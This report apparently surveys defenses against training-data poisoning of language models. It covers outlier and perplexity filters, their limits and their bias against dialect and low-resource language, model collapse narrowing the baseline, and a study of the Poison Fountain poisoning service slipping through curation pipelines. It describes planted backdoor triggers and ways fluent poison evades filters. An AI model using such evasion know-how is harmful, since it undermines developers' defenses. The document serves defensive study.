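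This artifact can be larger than the effects researchers look for. An earlier study by Liu reported that conservative users' comments became more alike after ChatGPT's release, while liberal users' comments changed far less. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference between the groups remained. They found no significant difference with any of the three encoders when they compared only comments of similar length.

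The 33% difference that Dolezal and colleagues found could also be partly due to length, if their machine-written and human passages differed in length. Their very low similarity scores look more like mpnet's than DeBERTa's, so the effect may be small, but a model with scores like mpnet's could still respond differently to length.

Length also matters to defenses that look for outliers among embeddings, such as the four that Draganov and colleagues tried. The choice of encoder could determine what counts as unusual. In Liu and Shu's data, a single direction accounted for 32% of the variation under DeBERTa, against 3% to 4% under the other two encoders. A spectral test looks for such a direction, and if that direction mostly reflects length, the test will rank very long or very short documents as suspicious whether or not anyone poisoned them.

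Subtracting the average embedding, as the spectral test does, may not be enough. When Liu and Shu subtracted it and rescaled the results, similarity under DeBERTa was 0.34 at ten words, 0.03 at forty and 0.32 at 150, so very short and very long comments each formed a separate group. Scoring documents only against others of similar length is a precaution that takes little extra work. It matters more when a corpus combines sources whose document lengths differ. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from each model, Qwen 3's math problems ran from 100 to 2,600 tokens and SmolLM2's from 4 to 4,000.

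## What does a narrower baseline do to an outlier test?

An outlier test usually flags a fixed share of its baseline, such as the top 1%, so its threshold depends on how widely the baseline's scores are spread. When machine-written text narrows that spread, the threshold moves closer to ordinary text. This makes crude poison easier to catch, but not fluent poison, and the test wrongly flags more human writing.

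### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. A filter scores each document by log-perplexity, the natural logarithm of its perplexity, and flags the highest-scoring 1% of the baseline. Scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution within each kind of text:

| Kind of text | Mean score | Standard deviation | Perplexity at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.6 | 0.4 | 37 |
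| Machine-written | 3.3 | 0.2 | 27 |
| Crude poison | 4.6 | 0.3 | 99 |
| Fluent poison | 3.3 | 0.2 | 27 |

The top 1% of a normal distribution begins 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The threshold with an all-human baseline is therefore 3.6 + 2.33 × 0.4, or 4.53. Crude poison averages slightly more than that, so the filter catches 59% of it. The filter catches almost no fluent poison, which would have to score six standard deviations above its own mean to reach the threshold.

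For a mixed baseline in which a share m is machine-written, the threshold t has to satisfy

(1 − m) × P(human score > t) + m × P(machine score > t) = 0.01.

When m is 80%, t is 4.26. That is still almost five standard deviations above the machine-written mean, so practically every false alarm is a human document. Human documents make up a fifth of the baseline but account for the whole 1% that is flagged, so the filter flags 5% of them.

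| Baseline | Threshold | Crude poison flagged | Fluent poison flagged | Human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 4.53 | 59% | almost none | 1% |
| 24% machine-written | 4.49 | 64% | almost none | 1.3% |
| 80% machine-written | 4.26 | 87% | almost none | 5% |
| All machine-written | 3.77 | 99.7% | 1% | 34% |

The second row uses the share of machine-written text that Visokay and colleagues estimated for the August 2026 web crawl, and little changes at that level. The effects become large when machine-written text dominates the baseline, as it would for a defender who screens a synthetic dataset and then applies the same threshold to other text.

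The threshold falls by 0.77 from the first row to the last. The lower mean accounts for 0.30 of this and the smaller spread for the other 0.47, so uniformity matters more here than predictability. In the last row, the filter flags fluent poison at the same 1% rate as clean machine-written text, which is no better than deleting documents at random.

A defender could avoid the extra false alarms by keeping the old threshold of 4.53. The filter would then flag only 1% of human text whatever the mix, but it would still miss 41% of the crude poison.

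The example probably exaggerates the narrowing. Its means are close to those Creanga and Dinu measured with GPT-2, but their machine-written samples varied more. If log-perplexity was normally distributed in their data, its standard deviation was about 0.46 for human text and 0.39 for machine-written text. With those values, replacing an all-human baseline with an all-machine one would raise detection of crude poison from 44% to 89%, and the filter would then flag about 8% of human text, compared with 34% in the example.

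### The limit on any test

A better threshold cannot rescue the test when clean and poisoned text have similar scores, because the detection rate minus the false-positive rate still cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the two. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) derives this inequality from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result about the errors of statistical tests. If clean scores have density p and poisoned scores have density q, the distance is

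TV = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx.

Each density is a curve with an area of 1 beneath it. The total variation distance is the area under either curve that lies outside their overlap, so it is 0 when the curves coincide and 1 when they never overlap. The gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate is widest when the test flags every score that is more probable for poisoned text than for clean text. Flagging a score that is more probable for clean text raises the false-positive rate by more than the detection rate.

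In the example, the distance between crude poison and clean text is 0.85 when the clean text is human and 0.99 when it is machine-written. For fluent poison it is 0.46 against human text and zero against machine-written text. With a mixture of clean text, the distance for fluent poison is

(1 − m) × TV(human, machine),

which gives 0.35 when 24% of the clean text is machine-written and 0.09 when 80% is. Because no total variation distance exceeds 1, this formula has a consequence beyond perplexity. On any score where fluent poison looks like ordinary machine-written text, the gap between the two rates can never exceed the human share of the clean text.

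*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applied the same inequality to detectors of machine-written text. These detectors lose power as models learn to write more like people. Poison detection has the reverse problem, because the clean text grows more like the poison.

One way for a defender to get around this limit is to judge documents in groups. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) showed that a small difference between two sources becomes detectable with enough independent samples from each. The number needed grows as 1/δ², where δ is the total variation distance for a single document. A distance of 0.09 would require on the order of a hundred samples. But the defender would have to know which documents belong together, and can't tell this when poison is scattered through a crawl.

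The other is to use a different measurement. Poison that changes a model's behavior must differ from clean data in some respect. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proved a version of this claim, in which no poisoned item can be statistically interchangeable with clean data. The test built on that proof needs some data known to be clean. The difference also need not look unusual. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used hats as a trigger, teaching a classifier to label photographs with hats as cats. Hats also appear in ordinary photographs, so their presence does not show that an image was tampered with. The paper argued that without assumptions about the clean data or the attack, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. Its method assumes that the trigger is the feature with the strongest effect on the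 model, which does not require the trigger to be rare or odd.

### Flagging text that is too predictable

The example's fluent poison differs from human text only in its lower perplexity, which a filter with only an upper threshold ignores. A two-sided filter also flags unusually predictable documents. With an all-human baseline and 0.5% flagged at each end, the thresholds are 2.57 and 4.63. This filter catches only about one in 8,000 fluent poison documents, because machine-written scores cluster well inside the human range. Raising the upper threshold also cuts detection of crude poison from 59% to 46%.

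Catching half of the fluent poison would require raising the lower threshold to 3.3, the machine-written mean. The filter would then also remove half of all ordinary machine-written documents and 23% of human documents. That might be acceptable to a developer who wanted to exclude machine-written text anyway, but a developer who paid to generate trillions of tokens would have to discard a large part of the training set to halve the poison count.

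Filters that select training text for quality often remove much more than 1% of it. Seo and colleagues discarded half of their corpus because earlier work had found that discarding half worked best. In the example, a filter that keeps the half of an all-human baseline nearest the median would reject 56% of machine-written documents. The same kind of filter, fitted to a baseline that is 80% machine-written, would reject 44% of machine-written documents and 75% of human ones. The human share of the corpus would then fall from 20% to about 10%.

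Seo and colleagues measured a related drawback on real data. Perplexity filtering raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score over 20 benchmarks from 5.8 without filtering to 8.2, but lowered its score on symbolic problems from 13.2 to 7.9. They suggest that the filter removed small but useful portions of the data, such as mathematics and program code.

People also write predictable text. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, cites a test in which seven detectors of machine-written text misclassified 61.3% of English-exam essays by non-native speakers. Such detectors often treat low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship, so a minimum-perplexity threshold strict enough to catch fluent poisoned text could also exclude writing by non-native speakers.

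### Rare poison in a large corpus

In most of the experiments described so far, poison made up at least 1% of the data the defender examined. It can be far rarer in the training set of a large language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They planted a simple backdoor that made a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. 100 documents were not enough. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents supplied 0.00016% of the training tokens.

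The poisoned documents contained long runs of random tokens, which a perplexity filter could catch. Continued training on clean text also weakened a second backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested. They did not check whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that some backdoors survive this training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but poison made up 0.1% of the data in that study. Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the 2025 study, cautions that the number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant for larger models or more harmful behavior.

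Suppose a corpus of one billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones. A filter that flags 1% of the corpus flags 10 million documents. If it catches all 250, one flagged document in 40,000 is poisoned. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flagged document would need more than 80 years of full-time work. If the poison is fluent and the corpus is all machine-written, the filter would flag poisoned documents at the same 1% rate as the rest, so it would catch two or three of the 250.

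These numbers are a much bigger problem for a defender who wants to find an attack than for one who only wants to blunt it. Deleting 10 million documents unread removes 1% of the corpus. This helps against crude poison. At the all-human baseline's 59% detection rate, about 102 of the 250 poisoned documents would remain, close to the number that failed in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. An attacker could respond by planting more. To have the same number survive as without a filter, the attacker would need about eight times as many documents at 87% detection and about 370 times as many at 99.7%. Against fluent poison, deletion at the 1% rate has almost no effect.

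To find the attack, the test would need a false-positive rate of about one in four million, which would produce about 250 false alarms. Stefan Axelsson made the same point in a 2000 paper about software that detects intruders in computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reported that most machine-learning systems for that task still raised false alarms on about one harmless event in a hundred. The best systems, which were rare, did so on about one in a thousand.

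A narrower baseline does help an outlier test catch crude poison. In the example, a threshold that flags one clean document in four million would catch 0.04% of crude poison if all clean text were human, and 84% if it were all machine-written. But that calculation assumes clean text still follows a bell curve five standard deviations from the mean. Real crawls contain many odd but harmless pages, such as lists of nouns and pages full of symbols, and these would probably outnumber the poison at that distance.

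*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this loss of precision in detectors that look for attacks on AI agents. One detector scored a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, it still raised 12 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, it would raise about 250 false alerts per true one. Poison at 250 in a billion is 4,000 times rarer than that 0.1%. The study also found that precision depends as much on which harmless cases the test set contains as on how rare attacks are, because some harmless cases resemble attacks.

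Web text has a comparable problem with language labels. When a program sorts a crawl by language, the few common-language documents it mislabels as a rare language can outnumber the documents actually written in that language. *FineWeb2* (2025), a paper on a multilingual training dataset, reports that text from a related major language sometimes makes up more than 90% of the documents labeled as a smaller one.

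### Who bears the false alarms

False alarms affect some human writers more than others. *FairOD* (2020) explains that outlier detectors in general look for statistical minorities, so they also tend to flag members of social minorities, whose data are scarce by definition.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine language models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and in African American English. The African American English version was harder for all nine to predict, by an average of about 0.56 in log-perplexity, the scale used in the example. Switching to African American English also changed the models' training updates about as much as deleting 15% of the characters did. A test based on those updates might therefore flag dialect as damaged text.

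If human text with a mean of 4.16 (the example's 3.6 plus Yang's 0.56) has the usual standard deviation of 0.4, the filter's false-positive rate for it would be:

- 18% with an all-human baseline;
- 40% with a baseline that is 80% machine-written;
- 84% with an all-machine baseline.

These figures are projected from short, formal problems to web documents, which may differ by more or less than the problems do. They do show that text in a dialect can be at a heavy disadvantage even before any machine-written text enters the baseline.

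Garland's work on student essays offers a way to check whether a better test could avoid this. For any group of writers, the average false-positive rate is at least the detection rate minus the total variation distance between the group's text and the text the test is meant to catch. In the example, the distance between the dialect's scores and those of crude poison is 0.48. Any test on this score that catches 87% of crude poison must therefore flag at least 39% of the dialect text, and the filter flags 40%. Doing much better would require a different score or information from outside the text.

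Filters already in use show a similar pattern. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran 16 automated filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream English. They also searched 12 training corpora, where the share of documents in African American English was as low as 0.007%. Even that figure may be too high, because human readers found no features of the dialect in many of the documents the search identified.

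A developer's choice of reference text also matters. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) points out that many quality filters use Wikipedia, books and news as their model of good writing, which is a judgment about whose language belongs in the data. According to a summary in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), that study found that the filter used for GPT-3 favored text from wealthier, urban and larger schools. *AboutMe* (2024) tested ten filters on website creators' descriptions of themselves, and the same summary reports that removal rates differed by topic and region.

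Languages with little text online tend to score high on perplexity too. In *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) used GPT-2 to score sentences in several languages written in the Latin alphabet. Indonesian and Albanian had higher perplexities than English and French. This is partly because GPT-2 was trained mostly on English, and a defender could use a different reference model. Jarvis and colleagues warn that automated curation may remove authentic but rare language and keep synthetic text.

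Some of the text that filters remove is worth removing. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) filtered Wikipedia editions in 50 languages and trained a small model on each version. The filters removed a larger share of the smaller editions, yet most models' scores on a topic-classification test changed by less than five percentage points. The Cebuano model improved by 12%, mainly because the filters had removed articles written by bots. But in some languages with little text to begin with, heavy filtering made the model worse, even where the deleted articles seemed to be written by bots.

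## Does training on model output keep narrowing the baseline?

The baseline could keep narrowing if each generation of models learned from the previous generation's text and wrote something even less varied. Researchers call this kind of decline model collapse. It happens reliably when each generation's output replaces all earlier data. If developers keep the earlier data and don't filter out unusual text, the decline is much milder, and by some definitions it doesn't happen at all.

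*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which models' output pollutes the training data of later models. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original data, meaning its rare items. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less. The paper traces the decline to three sources of error: finite samples, which are enough to cause collapse on their own; models that may be unable to represent the data exactly; and imperfect training procedures.

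### The simplest case

Suppose a document's score follows a normal distribution with variance σ². A modeler draws M scores, fits a normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood (choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable), draws M new scores from the fit, and repeats. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Because the sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, this estimate is slightly too small on average:

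E[σ̂²] = (1 − 1/M) σ².

Every round shrinks the expected variance by the same factor, so after t rounds

E[σ_t²] = (1 − 1/M)^t σ₀².

With M = 100, an average of about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs in which the variance grew pull up the average.

The tails shrink fastest. When the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, the standard deviation is about 0.6 of its original size. The share of output scoring more than one original standard deviation above the model's mean falls from 16% to 5%, and the share scoring more than 2.33 original standard deviations above it falls from 1% to about 0.006%.

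Rare words and phrases disappear in a similar way. If a phrase occurs in one document in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it. For a phrase that occurs in one document in 100, the chance is about 0.004%. Once a phrase is missing from the sample, it can't return, because the next model is trained only on that sample.

Each fit also adds a small error to the mean, and these errors accumulate. The expected variance of the output and the expected squared drift of its mean always sum to the original variance. After 100 rounds with M = 100, the expected variance has fallen by 63%, so the mean has drifted by about 0.8 original standard deviations (the square root of 0.63). A baseline fitted to this output would be off-center as well as narrow.

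Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the average shrinkage, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. The average stays level only because a few increasingly rare runs have increasingly large variances. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, found the same pattern when the mean is known. The expected squared error grows without limit, while the probability that almost no variance remains approaches 1.

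Larger samples slow the process. Xu and colleagues showed that when every round uses the same number of samples, the expected squared error of the mean grows by the same amount each round. If the sample size doubles every round, the total never exceeds twice the error of the first fit. In general, the sample size has to grow faster than linearly to keep the error bounded.

### Language and image models

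Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. They gave it each block of 64 tokens, had it write the next 64, and trained the next model on that output. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance declined only slightly.

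They also used the first model, trained on real text, to measure the perplexity of later generations' output. This amounts to an outlier test with a fixed baseline. Most of the output became more predictable, but a longer tail of very improbable text also appeared as errors accumulated. A baseline fitted to such output would have a narrow center and a long tail, and the tail could affect an outlier test more than the narrow center would.

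In the previous section's invented example, a filter that flagged the top 1% of scores caught 99.7% of crude poison when the baseline was all machine-written. Suppose 2% of that baseline were garbled output with a mean log-perplexity of 5.0. The garbled documents would fill the top 1%, the threshold would rise from 3.77 to 5.0, and the filter would catch only about 9% of crude poison. Collapse could therefore make crude poison easier or harder to catch, depending on how much garbled text developers remove first.

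Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, studied image generators under three arrangements:

- When each model trained only on earlier models' images, quality or variety declined.
- When developers added a fixed set of real images to every round, the decline was slower but still happened.
- When every round included enough new real images, quality and variety stopped declining. The result no longer depended on how good the first model was.

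The study also shows that variety falls faster when developers favor a model's most typical outputs, which they often do because these tend to look better. In the normal-distribution example, this is like drawing from a distribution whose variance is λ times the fitted one, with λ below 1. At λ = 0.9 and M = 100, only about 32% of the variance is left after ten rounds, less than the average left after 100 rounds of unbiased sampling. In the image experiments, biased sampling preserved quality but sped up the loss of variety.

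### Replacing data and adding to it

Old pages stay on the web when a new model appears, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the training data in each round with adding to it. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained a fresh model on the resulting data. Error on held-out stories rose over the generations when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept everything.

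The larger training sets don't fully explain the difference. When the researchers replaced the old data with an equally large set of purely synthetic stories, the models still got worse, though more slowly. The "real" stories that stabilized the loop were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows that keeping an original collection helps, but not whether having human text in it does.

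A simple regression model explains the result. Let d be the number of input features, T the number of data points added per round and σ² the noise in the data, and write c = σ²d / (T − d − 1). After n rounds, the expected error is

- with replacement: c × n
- with accumulation: c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always below c × π²/6.

After 100 rounds, the squared error is 100c if each round's data replaces the earlier data, and about 1.63c if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the data from round i makes up only 1/i of the collection when it is added, so its noise contributes c/i² to the squared error, and the sum of these terms stays bounded however many rounds are run.

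Accumulation also preserves most of the variance in the normal-distribution example. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the expected variance settles at sin(π/√M) / (π/√M) times its original value. For M = 100, that is 98%, however many rounds follow. Ott's master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), extended several such results from averages to almost every individual run.

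But rare features can disappear even when the error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but seemed to lose details such as glasses and accessories. Such rare features lie in the tails of the baseline, which outlier tests depend on.

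### The dispute over definitions

The disagreement is partly about what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers and finds eight definitions. Three define collapse as a rise in a model's average error, whether any rise, a catastrophic one or one without limit. Four concern the distribution of the model's output, which may lose its variance, its tails or whole categories, or gain items that never occurred in the original. The eighth concerns how much a model gains from additional data.

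Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. In one of Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments, error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. They called this collapse because error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because it had stopped rising. The OPT-125m experiment is also ambiguous. Error on real text leveled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, and Schaeffer and colleagues count the result as collapse only in the sense that new, improbable text appeared.

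They also argue that the most severe forms depend on unrealistic conditions, above all deleting all earlier data after each round. In the word-sampling example, the expected number of rounds before only one item survives is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution (a measure of its variety). They calculate that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse.

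Schaeffer and colleagues still expect models to lose some of the tails of real data, though they say it is unclear how much or how fast. Of the eight definitions, the one based on this loss is the most relevant to outlier tests. The evidence that models can avoid this loss is much weaker than the evidence that their average error stays bounded.

### Filters that remove variety

Developers filter new text before adding it to the old, and Qiao and colleagues proved that a filter can bring back collapse even when all earlier data is kept. In their model, the filter accepts the items closest to a preferred target, so the average of the collection moves to that target and the variance goes to zero.

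An outlier filter works in much the same way, because it keeps the text nearest the center of its baseline. Removing 0.5% from each end of a normal distribution cuts its variance by about 7.5%, and keeping only the middle half cuts it by 86%. Let ψ be the fraction by which a filter cuts the variance of new text. If all earlier data stays, the new text in round t makes up 1/(t + 1) of the collection, so the collection's variance falls by a fraction of about ψ/(t + 1). Over many rounds, the variance shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−ψ), a slow decline like the one Qiao and colleagues derived.

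The table shows roughly how much variance would remain after 100 rounds if the filter screened only new text and let 100 documents through each round.

| Filter | New data replaces old | New data joins old |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 98% |
| Keeps the middle 99% | less than 0.1% | about 70% |
| Keeps the middle half | practically none | about 2% |

Seo and colleagues' perplexity filter discarded half of its corpus, so the last row is plausible for a single round. But few developers would repeat the process 100 times with the same score, and real text varies in many ways that one score doesn't measure. The calculation still suggests that a defense that removes outliers could narrow its own future baseline more than sampling error does.

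Qiao and colleagues focused mainly on institutions such as hospitals, whose reference data covers only part of the population. They propose building a shared reference from several institutions without exchanging the raw data. In their experiments, this reduced the loss of variety.

### Mixtures of human and machine-written text

Recent work gives no single safe share of machine-written text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that training on mixed real and synthetic data is safe only while the synthetic share stays below limits that depend on the task. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data do not stop collapse, but it also cites work in which enough human data prevented it.

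*Model non-collapse* (Kanabar and Gastpar, 2025) studies the problem mathematically for simple distributions, with new real samples in every round. If the real share stays above some fixed level, not knowing which samples are real worsens the best possible estimate by only a constant factor. If the real share falls toward zero, that factor can grow without limit. In most practical cases, n samples with a real share α are then worth about nα² real samples if they are unlabeled, and about nα if each is labeled real or synthetic. At a real share of 10%, a million unlabeled documents would be worth about 10,000 real ones instead of 100,000. Records of which text is human would therefore become more valuable as the share of human text shrank.

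The largest experiment covers only one round of training on model output. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained the more than 1,000 models mentioned earlier, which had up to 3 billion parameters. Training on rephrased web pages caused no decline at the scales they considered. Textbook-style text that a generator wrote from scratch did worse, in a pattern that theories of collapse predict. Ordinary web text covered more of the vocabulary in their test sets than the synthetic text did, yet it didn't produce the best models. Developers who choose a training mix by how well the resulting models perform may therefore accept a narrower vocabulary.

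According to *SynthSentry* (2026), theoretical work suggests that collapse cuts off the tail of a distribution instead of thinning it evenly, so a test for collapse should measure rare items rather than averages. The paper also notes that earlier studies describe how collapse unfolds but not how to tell whether an unlabeled corpus is affected.

### Frozen and updated baselines

Even if model output stops getting narrower, the mix of text on the web will keep changing. A defender can freeze the baseline, for example by using only text from before 2022, or update it with each new crawl.

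A frozen baseline stays free of later poison, but a test that compares whole collections against it would flag nearly every new crawl. With the invented scores used earlier, a crawl that is 24% machine-written has an average log-perplexity 0.072 below that of human text. Comparing 1,000 documents from each period would detect this difference about 98% of the time. The alarm would not be evidence of poison, since 250 crude poisoned documents in a billion would move the average by only 0.00000025.

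Tests that score single documents behave differently. The example's frozen perplexity threshold of 4.53 flags almost no machine-written text because that text is more predictable than the baseline. A frozen test of style or word choice could flag most of it, as detectors of machine-written text are designed to do.

An updated baseline produces fewer alarms because slow changes become part of it. At the recent growth rate that Visokay and colleagues estimated, the machine-written share rises by less than one percentage point from one crawl to the next. Comparing 1,000 documents from each of two consecutive crawls would detect that increase only slightly more often than it would raise a false alarm. Several hundred thousand documents would be enough to detect it, but a test that sensitive would also flag many harmless changes.

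The same problem affects a baseline that combines old and new data. Suppose each update moves the baseline a fraction w of the way toward the newest data, and the data moves by g each round. The gap between them settles at g/w, so an alarm set at distance τ will never sound if g is less than wτ, however far the data eventually moves. A larger w reduces false alarms from ordinary change, but it also lets faster deliberate changes go undetected.

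### A gradually poisoned detector

Security researchers demonstrated this weakness long before machine-written text was common. In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector for unusual traffic on large computer networks. The detector used past traffic as its baseline and worked much like one of the defenses Koh and colleagues studied, which scores how much of an item lies outside the main directions of the data.

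The attacker in the study added traffic during the training period so that a later attack would look normal. Moderate amounts substantially raised the chance of escaping detection. In a slower version also tested, the attacker increased the added traffic over several weeks while the operator regularly retrained the detector. With each retraining, the detector learned to treat some of the added traffic as normal, which made the next increase less conspicuous.

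To fix this, they chose the main directions using a robust measure of spread, based on the median distance from the median, instead of variance. A few extreme values can greatly increase a variance but hardly move a median. They also changed how the detector set its threshold. Poisoning had little effect on the new detector, which kept a much better balance between missed attacks and false alarms.

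This remedy would help against a small amount of extreme poison, but fluent poison would still pass, and the filter would flag more human documents when most of the baseline is machine-written. In the invented baseline that is 80% machine-written, with the threshold 2.33 units of spread above the center, the filter flags about 15% of human documents if it uses the ordinary mean and standard deviation. It flags about 25% if it uses the median and the robust measure, scaled to match the standard deviation on normal data, because these estimates limit the influence of human text as they would limit that of poison.

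### Poison across generations

The closest experiments measure how poison spreads through model output, not how well a defense detects it over time. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained models on poisoned data and examined the text those models wrote. With ordinary attacks, less than 0.1% of the output contained the poison, even when the original training data was heavily poisoned, because few of the prompts used to generate the new text touched on the poisoned subject. An attack designed to spread did carry over, so generating new text does not reliably remove poison from old data. The study covered only one generation.

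*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies repeated training on model output. Users choose which of a model's outputs will train the next one, and some users choose maliciously. The model still moves toward what ordinary users want if the malicious choices are positively correlated with theirs. If the correlation is negative, this is no longer guaranteed, and adding real data does not restore the guarantee. The malicious users select from the model's ordinary output, so an outlier test might not flag any single item.

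No published experiment appears to have tested a poisoning defense across successive generations of models trained on model output, so the claim that model collapse weakens these defenses is an inference. It is most plausible when a developer repeatedly generates, filters and discards text in a closed loop, and least plausible for a growing web archive that keeps its older pages.

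## Do filters catch harmful text that reads normally?

Filters usually miss harmful text that reads normally, whether people or models wrote the clean text around it. They have caught such text mainly when it differed from the clean text in subject or type and the filter's score measured that difference.

### A poisoning service on the public web

Most studies of poisoning use attacks that researchers designed. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined tools that opponents of AI already run. One of these, Poison Fountain, is a web service that generates text and code with deliberate errors. Website owners can redirect crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI training, to its output.

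In August 2026 the researchers collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, of which 968 were text and 1,003 were code. Three reviewers checked a sample of 322 for false statements, broken logic, nonexistent programming functions and misuse of real ones. They found at least one defect in 66.5% of the code documents and 69.6% of the text documents. One program had two branches of a condition swapped, and one fluent news item about a baseball game named a team that does not exist. The reviewers checked only the service's output, so the study does not show how often ordinary code contains similar mistakes.

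Developers clean training data with a curation pipeline, a fixed sequence of filters. The pipeline for StarCoder2, a family of code models, removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, and files with very long lines or too few letters and digits. Poison Fountain code passed it 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for unfiltered code from GitHub and 95.3% for The Stack, a curated collection of code. Of the audited code that passed, 65.2% was defective, almost the same share as before filtering.

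Simple checks of the code's contents did no better. Almost all of the code (99.7%) was syntactically valid. Unresolved references to software packages were less common in Poison Fountain code (3.0%) than in The Stack (10.0%), so a filter for them would remove a larger share of genuine code than of poison. A word-frequency ratio would also have little repetition to detect, since every defect the reviewers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 responses.

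These results show what the filters let through, but not what harm it does, because Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output. StarCoder2 also draws on code repositories, so somebody would have to upload the code before it could enter such a dataset. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl stored only 14 documents from the Poison Fountain feed. Souly and colleagues' figure of about 250 documents is not a useful comparison, because it applies to coordinated examples of one backdoor, not scattered errors.

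### Filters that judge format

Three pipelines for web text kept very different shares of the documents from Poison Fountain, as the table shows.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The FineWeb pipeline removes 87% of Poison Fountain text, but it also removes nearly all genuine technical documentation, which most of the poison imitates. A single rule, that most words must contain a letter, accounted for 97.2% of the Poison Fountain removals. Documentation is full of numbers and symbols, so it often breaks this rule whether or not its contents are true. A developer who relaxed the rule to keep more documentation would also let in more of the poison.

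Few unfiltered web pages survived, mainly because only 28.1% of them were in English. Of those that passed the language check, 33.2% survived FineWeb's filters and 46.8% survived C4's. Poison Fountain text therefore survived less often than ordinary English pages in FineWeb and slightly more often in C4.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of format directly. They filled web pages with nonsense from a Markov generator, a simple program that picks each word based on which words tend to follow the previous ones, and then changed one formatting feature at a time. One small change raised the share of pages that survived FineWeb from 16.4% to 91.9%, although the text was still nonsense.

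A perplexity filter is much better at catching nonsense text. Nepenthes, another tool in the study, traps crawlers in an endless maze of Markov-generated pages. Only about 1% of these pages passed the filter after the researchers removed the formatting tags. With the tags left in, 68.1% passed when the generator was trained on books and 23.4% when it was trained on web text. The tags are highly predictable, so they lower a page's average perplexity and hide the odd wording, and a defender has to remove them before scoring.

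The same measure fails on Poison Fountain. Its text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for a sample of FineWeb, and it was also more predictable under two larger scoring models. A filter that removes surprising text would therefore tend to remove ordinary web pages first. The poison was more predictable even though people probably wrote most of FineWeb, since the released dataset stops at mid-2025 and contains many older pages. The researchers did not measure how much of their sample was machine-written.

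### Learned quality classifiers

Some pipelines also score pages with a trained model, called a quality classifier, and keep only those above a threshold. Unlike an outlier test, the classifier scores pages by how closely they resemble a chosen ideal, which may be rare in the corpus. A poisoned document can therefore score higher than an average web page if it looks more like that ideal.

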